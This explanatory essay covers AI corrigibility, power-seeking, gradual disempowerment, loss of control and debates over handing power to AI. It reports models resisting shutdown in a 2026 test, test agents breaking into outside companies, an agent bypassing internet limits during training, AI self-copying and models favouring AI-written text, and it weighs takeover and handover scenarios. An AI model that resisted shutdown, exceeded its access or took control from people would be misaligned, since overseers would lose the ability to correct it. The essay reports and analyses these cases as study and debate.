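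Ordinary goals don't make a machine corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about a machine that can influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button. Under six assumptions, the machine will prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. One assumption, which some designs for corrigibility reject, is that the machine cares only about the outcome and not about whether it interfered with the button.

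*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert any goal into a version that accepts updates. It points out that the off-switch result applies only to machines that already try to serve a human's interests, and building such machines is an unsolved problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine a small set of separate safety values and proves that they guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes a research programme for training models for corrigibility alone, but does not yet have a result.

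A corrigible machine defers to people even when they are wrong. If the minister errs a tenth of the time and the bad case has probability 0.02, waiting for her is worth 8.78 and acting is worth 9.4, so waiting loses an average of 0.62 per decision. Thorstad argues that existing corrigible designs also make machines perform worse, and calls this a high "safety tax". A corrigible machine also serves whoever controls the switch, so corrigibility protects the public from the machine but not from a bad minister.

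Thorstad doubts that the danger is great enough to justify the tax. The most comprehensive test he knows of, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

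Thorstad is right that this is weak evidence about catastrophes, since nothing in the test could cause serious harm and most of the thirteen models showed little resistance. It is also weak evidence about the off-switch game, because the models had a task to finish and conflicting instructions, and nothing suggests that they resisted because they had estimated the researchers' wishes and judged the shutdown an error. The three most resistant models date from 2025, and the test can't rule out that stronger models might infer people's wishes well enough for the argument to apply to them.

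### Valuing the choice itself

In all these games, the human's decision matters only for its outcome. A designer could instead have the machine value people making decisions for its own sake. Suppose it adds c to the value of any outcome the minister chooses. Waiting for her is then worth 8.78 + c, and the machine defers if c is at least 0.62, even though it expects her decision to be slightly worse than its own. Unlike artificial uncertainty, this lets the machine believe whatever the evidence supports.

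Choosing c is difficult. If the stakes of the closure were a hundred times higher, c would have to be at least 62. A fixed c therefore protects small decisions but not decisions about wars and national budgets, which the obsolescence scenario is about. If c has no limit, the machine will let the toddler stop the car on a motorway. A designer could make c grow with the stakes and depend on who is choosing, but would then have to decide how competent a person must be before her choice counts.

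The machine also needs a definition of what counts as her choice. A machine that valued only the act of choosing would allow Asimov's Machine to steer the factory manager, since he still places every order himself. To protect human agency, it would have to value people's decisions affecting what happens, and so accept that some of the effects will be bad.

The machine also can't infer c from her behaviour. If the minister lets it set the budget for a year, she may care little about deciding, or she may care a great deal but be tired. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from Milli and colleagues' argument for disobedience that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. It might even change her into someone who pursued her goals more efficiently, which would count as an improvement by their measure. They note that their mathematics doesn't yet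 include "mental integrity" or "self-determination", so a designer who wants the machine to respect either would have to add it deliberately.

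## How people could stop mattering without being opposed

A machine whose designers never taught it to value people's choices could bypass those choices without disliking anyone or thinking anyone had chosen badly. Suppose a finance ministry's system must pay invoices on time, and the minister's approval takes three days. To the system, her approval is a delay, like a slow connection to the bank, and it may find a way to pay without her.

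*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AIs that put many people out of work and "may not even be aware of what a human is". El Louadi and Ben Romdhane use "cognitive indifference" to describe a superintelligence that optimises the planet's resources without regard for humanity's existence. Getting from one skipped human signature to a world where people don't matter takes further argument, which some writers base on the goals of a very powerful machine and others on competition among the firms and states that use machines.

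### Why intelligence might not bring concern for people

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a system could predict patients and voters brilliantly but use this ability only to process more forms. If the thesis is right, we can't count on a machine to start caring about people once it is clever enough to understand them. Philosophers who think that moral truths motivate anyone who grasps them would disagree. The thesis is also only about which combinations are possible, so we can't use it to predict which goals machines will actually have.

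Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* fills part of this gap. Some things, such as money, computing power and freedom from interference, help with a wide range of goals, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) states the idea mathematically, defining power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Suppose a machine can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal gives each of the ten outcomes a random value, the best outcome requires staying on nine times out of ten.

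Developers don't pick goals at random, though. They train systems for particular work and try to correct the ones that misbehave. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that this correction could backfire. Seeking power often produces results that training rewards, so punishing the obvious cases may teach a system to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely.

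Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the argument from instrumental convergence moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that machines would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost its own. Slight misalignment isn't enough, because a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without threatening anyone.

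Thorstad also notes that many examples of machines learning bad goals involve very simple systems. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. He expects language models to do better because they understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal and its reasons are good evidence that the model could recognise what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about how an agent would behave many hours into a difficult task.

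*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) concludes that instrumental convergence is at least partly true but may not predict much, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Control of a port, for example, is more useful to a machine that ships ore than to one that proves theorems. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

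Instrumental convergence is also an odd explanation of indifference, because a machine that tries to avoid interference has to keep track of the people who could interfere, especially those who could switch it off. On this account, it could safely ignore human decisions only once people could no longer stop it. Until then, those decisions would strongly affect what it does.

### Ants and gorillas

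People who build a road across an anthill usually have nothing against ants. They want a road and don't consider the ants. The comparison is popular in writing about AI because it shows that something powerful can do harm without ill will.

But ants can't ask the builders to move the road. In *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace points out that ants could do useful work for us if we could explain what we wanted. People can explain things to a machine trained on human writing, and it can answer. People also currently design the machines, own the land they run on and can cut off their power, while ants have no such control over road-builders. The comparison at best describes where people might end up if they lost these advantages.

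Russell's comparison with gorillas is closer. Humans and gorillas had a common ancestor about ten million years ago. Gorillas' survival now depends on what humans do, and humans didn't need to hate gorillas to gain this power over them. As Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?*, Russell asks whether people could keep their "supremacy and autonomy" among much more intelligent machines.

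Unlike gorillas, who had no say in what humans would be like, people design the machines that might surpass them. Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people want to dominate because natural selection gave them that drive, and that there is no reason for machines people design to share it. This is a good reply to anyone who expects an intelligent machine to seek dominance as people do. It doesn't answer Bostrom, whose argument requires no such drive, or address the ministry's payment system, which is built only to pay invoices.

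*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down podcast guests' arguments. It compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also expects everyone to have an AI assistant that will block manipulation like a spam filter and be at least as clever as any AI trying to manipulate them.

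That assistant might protect people's lives and savings. But someone who can't tell which messages are manipulative also can't check what the assistant has blocked, so she would have to rely on its judgement. LeCun's remedy would protect people from a hostile machine better than it would preserve their influence.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Competition could make people irrelevant even if no machine had goals beyond its assigned work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. They think it matters more that these systems have always needed human work and thought to function. We tend to overlook this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

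Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. Firms sell to people who have money, and most people have money because other firms need their work. If machines do that work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, whatever happens to the hourly wage for the work that remains. Managers who closely supervise their AI systems lose business to competitors who let theirs act faster. Once students expect machines to take over a profession, fewer train for it, which makes it harder to keep people in the profession.

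Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people could grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, and the change might look like a boom. In the absolute case, machines outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as ideas that spread from host to host. An ideology that ruined its believers used to run out of them, which limited the damage. If machines could write, spread and act on ideas themselves, an ideology could survive even if it was disastrous for people. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same character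 after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues admit that Sydney did little harm. Human users also did much of the spreading, so the example is better evidence that machines can preserve culture than that they can replace its human audience.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that plans to shoot protesters has to find soldiers who will do it, unless it has automated weapons. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with states that live on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. The comparison is useful but not decisive, since Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

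In the paper's most extreme scenario for the state, systems "route around human input as a source of error or delay". A minister could learn to make fewer errors, but the systems could still bypass her for being slow.

When people use one of these institutions to repair another, they rely more on an institution that AI is also weakening. Suppose machines take most jobs, and the government responds by taxing AI firms and paying everyone an income. Citizens then depend on the government for money, while it no longer depends on their taxes. If the government also restricts manipulative AI content, it gains power over what people hear. Voters could demand more control over the government, but this helps only if their opinions are still their own, and the content they see shapes those opinions. Meanwhile, the AI firms can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising.

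Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them and react, and their expectations can change events, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Jedlička therefore expects major social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist.

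He is right that the account contains too little resistance. Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance would be difficult, but people might still try. Strikes and tax revolts work because somebody needs the strikers' work or the rebels' money, and on this account that need disappears. So resistance would be far more effective early on. It could also speed up the process, since a government frightened by unrest has an extra reason to buy automated police.

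### Selection and breeding

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes competition among AI systems as a form of evolution. Natural selection needs variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how successfully variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet these conditions because firms will use different agents and copy the successful ones. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it will sometimes earn more. Hendrycks calls traits "selfish" if they spread an AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI has selfish feelings.

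Suppose 1% of agents follow the looser rule, and in each round of copying they spread 10% faster than the rest. After 100 rounds, the ratio of loose to strict agents has grown from 1/99 to 1.1¹⁰⁰/99, or about 139 to 1, so more than 99% of agents follow the looser rule, even if no firm wanted this outcome.

Boudry and Friederich object that AI development is more like breeding dogs than evolution in the wild. Developers choose which systems to copy, and can select for obedience as breeders select for docility. Developers also borrow ideas from rivals and redesign systems from scratch, whereas natural selection works mostly through small inherited changes. Even ruthless competition between firms doesn't have to favour ruthless products, since customers may want safe ones, as airline passengers do.

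In the example above, developers only have to find and withdraw a tenth of the loose agents in each round to stop them from spreading, since 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether developers can recognise loose agents.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry argued in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that we are further from an ecosystem than they suggest, and made a similar case in a commentary for the scientific journal that published their paper. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer the commentary by arguing that breeding can fail too. As systems become more complex, breeders can test only how they behave, and tests may never reveal rare but catastrophic behaviour. They also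 cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission, though they accept that this ability did not evolve. Their point about testing is stronger than their appeal to the shared "intuition" of experts, because it identifies what a breeder could miss.

Breeding may keep AI agents docile without keeping people relevant. A firm that wants obedient agents will probably also want agents that need little supervision, and if it gets both, it can dismiss the supervisors. Boudry and Friederich's objection therefore weakens Hendrycks's prediction of selfish machines much more than it weakens the argument about gradual disempowerment.

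### Machines that choose machine-written text

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues, including Kulveit, tested whether language models already disadvantage people without being instructed to. They gave several models pairs of texts about the same product, scientific paper or film, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which item to buy or recommend. The models weren't told who had written each text. Human raters compared pairs of the same kind. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the machine-written text.

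| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

If the machine-written text were simply better, people should have preferred it about as often as the models did. In five of the six comparisons, people preferred it less often, and the gap for products is very large. The models' true preference might be even stronger than measured, because some models tended to pick whichever text came first. The researchers showed each pair in both orders to balance this out, but a model that picked the first text in 80% of cases, and the machine's text in 90% of the rest, would choose the machine's text only 58% of the time overall.

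The human data for the comparison are limited, because only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of item, and they weren't spending their own money. The models are also several generations old. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the machine's prose makes whatever it describes seem better, but they can't rule out that part of the effect is ordinary social bias, triggered by signs of a writer's background.

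*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a related experiment with 2,245 human-written résumés. It found that models used to assess applicants can favour résumés they wrote themselves over equivalent ones written by people and by other models. The models seem to reward a familiar style, since a general preference for machines over people wouldn't explain why they also favour their own résumés over those of other models.

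The motive makes little difference to a shopkeeper who writes her own descriptions. If customers' AI assistants choose what to buy, she loses sales until she pays for a model to write for her, a cost that Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". They also worry, more speculatively, that AI agents could come to deal mostly with each other and gradually stop dealing with people. The study measures single choices by assistants, so it supports the first concern much better than the second.

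### Who does the work and who checks it

AI companies are the best place to look for early signs of people losing their role, because they can adopt their own products immediately. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervise the work.

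As machines write faster, checking their work takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a team spends four days writing a program and one day reviewing it. If a machine cuts the writing to 0.4 days, the whole job takes 1.4 days, and about 70% of that is review. The reviewers now have more influence, since nothing happens until they finish. But a manager who wants the job done faster has little left to cut except their review.

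Such a bottleneck may also exist outside the AI companies. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Human review may account for part of the gap. Weak demand could also explain it, since downloads didn't rise to match.

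The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would see this gap as normal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new technology changes the economy only as fast as organisations can change how they work, which often takes decades. They expect people to remain in control, with more and more jobs consisting of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. Firms also have a commercial reason to keep control, because an AI system can make expensive mistakes.

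Evidence from OpenAI partly supports them. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern" for tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but added that "people still set our research priorities". People also still matter to the results, since more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours by OpenAI's agents needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

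Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals and courts, where mistakes can do serious harm and procedures change slowly. It is weaker for software, where Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in under two years. Their reply about incentives also assumes that the mistakes human oversight prevents would cost firms more than the delays it causes. This may be true now, but firms that find the delays cost more will have a reason to drop oversight, even if they value control as much as before.

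### Crossing a boundary and having a view about people

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published its investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, in August. About 1,200 agents that the test should have kept isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

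Anthropic similarly disclosed that month that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a wider pause. People could still intervene, though OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were probably responsible for the July incident.

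These incidents are evidence against Thorstad's hope that agents that understand human instructions well will stay within them. The agents could presumably have explained why breaking into another company was wrong. But hacking tests reward agents for getting past barriers, so the two July cases are weaker evidence about how an agent that books flights or pays invoices would behave.

The incidents are also poor evidence that the agents had any view about human agency. An agent can cross a boundary because it fails to connect the rule with what it is doing, or because it understands the rule but gives more weight to finishing its task. It can do either without believing that people shouldn't make the rules. METR's finding about motive fits the second explanation best, since the agents appeared to be pursuing a higher score. But METR inferred that motive from what the agents did and wrote,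 and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal why it acted.

Researchers could test whether a system disregards human decisions in particular or obstacles in general by changing where a limit comes from. If a payment system bypasses a minister's approval as readily as it bypasses an identical check by another program, it is disregarding obstacles in general. If it complies with the program's check but bypasses hers, even when both are equally slow and accurate, it is treating human decisions as inferior. Engineers could try to fix general disregard by giving instructions more weight or building stronger barriers, but a system that discounted human decisions in particular might also discount the engineers' corrections.

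## Losing control, delegating it and handing it over

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer set, correct or stop what AI systems do, and have no clear way to regain that ability. If a payment system bypasses a minister's approval, people haven't necessarily lost control of it, because engineers may still be able to correct it. People could lose control by voting to give it up, even though the phrase suggests a defeat.

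### The parts of control

To control the ministry's system, the minister has to be able to set its goals, see what it does, correct it and stop it. She can lose some of these abilities while her formal powers stay the same. Suppose the system makes 40,000 payments a day, of which 40 are wrong, and her staff have time to check 200. If they check at random, they will find about one wrong payment every five days. She has the authority to correct the others but never learns about them. A second program could pick out suspicious payments, but then her staff would depend on that program to find the errors.

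The system could also be hard to stop even though the switch works. If it pays pensions and the ministry has dismissed the clerks who used to handle them, switching it off would leave pensioners without money.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out that people who write about losing control rarely define control. Most descriptions are about control of the AI itself. For example, the paper cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the idea of AI systems operating outside human control. Chin and colleagues instead ask whether people can still do what they want, and define control as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them.

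The condition about foregone conclusions excludes an important case, in which the minister always happens to want what the machine was going to do anyway. She gets everything she wants, but she has no control, because the machine would have done the same thing whatever she wanted.

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. Each can fail without any machine seizing power, as these examples from the ministry show.

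| Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | Parliament can't agree on a new budget, so the system keeps last year's targets |
| A working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening | The minister learns of a wrong payment after the money has gone |
| "Requisite variety", or enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way | Her staff can check 200 payments out of 40,000 |
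| Alignment between the goals of different parts | One office rewards fast payment while another needs time to look for fraud |

Systems far less capable than superintelligence can therefore reduce people's control just by disrupting the arrangements they rely on. How much control people lose also depends on which people and which decisions we consider. The minister might lose control of individual payments but keep control of the budget. Even if she had full control of both, the public might have no control over either.

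The definition is too generous in one respect. It counts people as in control even if they don't control the machines, as long as they can achieve their goals. This may be fine while people's goals and the machines' behaviour stay compatible. But if either changes, people will need some way to correct or stop the machines, and without one their success isn't reliable.

### Consent, recovery and benefit

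Power can pass from people to machines in several ways, which differ in whether people agreed to it, whether they can take the power back and whether the machines serve them.

| | Did people agree? | Can they take the power back? | Do the systems serve them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takeover** | No | No, or only by force | Probably not, but they might |
| **Drift** | To many small steps, but never to the result | Early on, then less and less | Often at first |
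| **Delegation** | Yes | Yes | That is the intention |
| **Handover** | Yes | Perhaps for a while | That is the intention |
| **Succession** | Perhaps | No | They don't have to |

Gradual disempowerment happens through drift, and succession means that AI takes humanity's place. Delegation turns into handover as the decisions become larger and harder to reverse. A minister who lets an AI system pay invoices has delegated a task, but if the country lets the system decide what public money should be spent on, it has handed over a large part of its government.

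The questions can be hard to answer even for some familiar arrangements. A pilot who engages the autopilot has agreed to it, can disconnect it with a button, and gets the height and heading she selected. This is delegation, but she can take back control only if she can still fly the aircraft. Skill fades without practice, as Bainbridge observed in chemical plants, so a pilot who could take over in her first year may, by her twentieth, still be able to disconnect the autopilot but no longer fly well enough to take over.

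A regent rules for a monarch who is still a child. The child hasn't agreed to this and can't dismiss the regent, but the arrangement has an end date. Philippe d'Orléans governed France for Louis XV from 1715 until 1723, when the king came of age at thirteen. In England in 1483, Richard, Duke of Gloucester, became protector for the twelve-year-old Edward V and took the throne himself within three months. So a regency is only temporary if somebody can make the regent leave. Regency would also be a poor model for rule by AI, because a child eventually becomes competent enough to rule alone. People would probably fall further behind the machines, so they would never reach a point at which the machines ought to give power back.

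Central banks come closer to what careful delegation to AI might look like. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates. The government still chooses the inflation target, Parliament can change the law, and the Treasury can overrule the Bank in an emergency. Voters in the euro area have less recourse, because changing the European Central Bank's mandate would require every EU member state to ratify a treaty. A government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates and deal with the inflation later, so the public may be better off if ministers can't easily interfere. It can therefore be sensible to make delegated power slow to take back, as long as taking it back remains possible.

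Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, has a clause that forbids amendments that would abolish its basic protection of human dignity or the democratic form of the state. No parliamentary majority can repeal these principles, so the recovery test seems to count heavily against the clause, but it removes only a few options. It also depends on judges, officials and police officers to enforce it. If nearly all Germans wanted a different constitution, they could adopt one, and the Basic Law's last article provides for the law's replacement. If machines enforced the clause, they would stop an aspiring dictator who had won over the police, but they would also stop a whole population that had good reasons to change it.

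### Choices that people can't reverse

Suppose 70% of a country's voters decide to let an AI system govern permanently. They give it command of the police and ownership of the data centres it runs on, so that no faction can seize it. It governs well. Twenty years later, 60% of voters want to make their own decisions again, even if this makes them poorer, and the system refuses to give up power.

These people have lost control, even though nobody deceived them or forced them to do anything, because they can't set the system's goals, correct it or stop it, and they have no way to regain that ability. They lost control when the decision became irreversible, not when they changed their minds. That may have happened after the day of the vote, and nobody may have noticed until people tried to reverse the decision.

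People often make irreversible choices, such as having children or donating a kidney, and forbidding them would itself reduce people's control. That is a good reason not to treat every irreversible choice as a mistake. But voters who hand over a government also decide for people who had no vote, whereas a kidney donor gives up only her own kidney. If people vote from the age of 18 until they die at about 80, and the population is steady, nearly half the electorate thirty years later will have been too young to vote on the handover.

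Ezra Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian version of a New York Times column, imagines offering Americans a red button. If they press it, China becomes by far the most powerful country in the world, and Americans can barely follow what is happening at the frontier of science or the economy. In return they become richer than ever, with new medicines and cheap energy, and may never have to work. They can't take back control afterwards. Klein thinks many technologists imagine a similar bargain, with AI in China's place.

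In Klein's example, Americans who pressed the button would have agreed to the bargain and would benefit from it, so the example nearly isolates the question of whether people can recover control. But rivalry with China complicates it, because people might refuse out of national pride. We could separate the two motives by offering a second button with the same benefits and a right to cancel after ten years. People who would press only the second button care about being able to reverse the decision, while those who would refuse both probably object to being ruled by outsiders, or to being ruled at all.

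A right to cancel a handover is of little use unless people can enforce it. Dean Ball's August 2026 essay, *These Parchment Barriers*, takes its title from James Madison's phrase for written limits on power. Ball leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but was giving his own opinion. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he warns that automation could let rulers do without soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A promise to return power after a handover might then become unenforceable, even if it stayed in the constitution.

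In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers asked for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for AI deployments that are hard to reverse, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026).

### Alexander's case for handover

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, complained that critics of "AI successionism" were confusing two views. He uses *successionism* for the view that AIs should take over even if they kill people or override their interests, and he calls this very bad. *Handoverism*, which he finds plausible, puts human interests first but holds that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests well.

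He compares the state to a service provider. He argues that if robots can collect rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, a city should let them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. The comparison is persuasive about the benefits of handing over a job, but it leaves out how people could take the job back. A city unhappy with its rubbish robots can cancel the contract, and the courts and police will enforce the cancellation. If the government itself consists of robots that also command the police, nobody is left to enforce anything against it.

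Alexander makes five proposals, from weakest to strongest, beginning with these:

- *Kemalist AI*: military AIs are loyal to democracy itself, so that no official can use them for a coup.
- *President Claude*: a constitutional amendment lets a well-aligned AI stand for president.
- *Parliament of Angels*: each citizen trains an AI on her political views, and it negotiates and votes for her unless she overrides it.

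The reasoning behind Kemalist AI starts from nearly the same premise as Ball's essay. Once machines replace the workers and soldiers who might refuse to serve a tyrant, the machines have to take orders from somebody. If that is the president, the president can stage a coup. If three senior officials must all approve each order, they can stage one together. Alexander can imagine requiring approval from 51% of voters, but doubts anyone would implement this. The remaining option is to give the machines the loyalty to democracy that soldiers have now. He accepts that this is a way of handing over control, and says it differs from our present reliance on soldiers mainly because it is "more final".

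Another difference is that soldiers have separate consciences. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers, a single refusal is enough to stop it, and each soldier independently has a 1% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the soldiers are 1,000 copies of one model that all make the same choice, the chance is 99%. Real soldiers influence one another, so they offer much less protection than this, but still more than the copies would. An army of copies is very safe if its developers got the model's values right, but if they didn't, none of the copies will dissent. Using several different models would help, as long as they didn't all share the same flaw.

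Parliament of Angels makes control easiest to recover, because each citizen can overrule her AI representative at any time. But she would still have to notice when to overrule it. If her AI spends thousands of hours negotiating a tax law with millions of other AIs, she may be in the position of Bainbridge's operator, who had to check the decisions of a computer that the company trusted more than it trusted him.

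### The company that runs without people

Ball attacked the idea of handover in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, which he adapted as *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website. The essay again gives his own views. The consensus in the title is the expectation that human primacy in the world will end, which Ball thinks is widespread in the AI industry but seldom stated openly.

Ball's main example is a company whose AI systems do almost everything, including research, contract negotiation, investment and manufacturing. They do this work better than any competitor, even one whose employees use AI. Human involvement only slows the company down, so its owners have a strong reason to "take their hands off the wheel". If the same happens throughout the economy, people give up their primacy in commerce, and markets may come to serve the demands of machines at least as much as human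 demands. Ball leaves open what would follow. Machines that valued people highly might share their wealth, a small elite might hold on to power, or everyone might become irrelevant.

Each owner in this story agrees to hand over one company and can formally reverse that decision. But an owner who puts people back in charge loses business to those who don't, so she must be willing to lose the company to regain control of it. Through these separate decisions, society gradually loses control of the economy without anyone having agreed to it. The story assumes that human involvement only adds delay, which is plausible for routine transactions but harder to defend for decisions about the company's purpose.

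The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that Ball defended "human chauvinism", the view that AI systems may join the human conversation but people should continue to lead it. He suggested restricting knowledge of advanced AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, using agreements and incentives to avoid driving development underground. The Salient objects that this could create a government-run monopoly, and that Ball says little about what people would do with the leading role they had kept. The first objection is serious by Ball's own standards. In his August essay he treats the concentration of power as the largest long-run risk from AI, and a few trusted people with all the advanced AI would be well placed to do without everyone else's cooperation.

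### The executives' quarrel

On 18 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the New York Times that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" and warned that AI could gain control by accident as well as by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that it would be a terrible idea, though the two differed about risks and safeguards. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Brockman's concern about monitoring AI systems. Researchers can now read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but this may become less useful as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

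Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted an essay on 22 November, two days after a mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Wang as writing that we "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field, or of AI that improves itself without constraint. He wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he didn't say whether Meta was on that path. Wang mentioned that Meta had delayed its model Muse, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had asked all AI companies to devote most of their computing power to customers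 instead of self-improvement.

On 25 November, the news site Axios reported on views inside Anthropic, citing unnamed sources. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* says the report describes a consensus among some employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* gives a milder version, in which some employees believe humanity may eventually need to hand over certain decisions. The difference matters because a person can expect a handover, or think it will become necessary, without wanting it.

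Anthropic disputed the report. A spokesperson said that Amodei had consistently argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Both statements could be true even if some employees hold the views Axios attributed to them.

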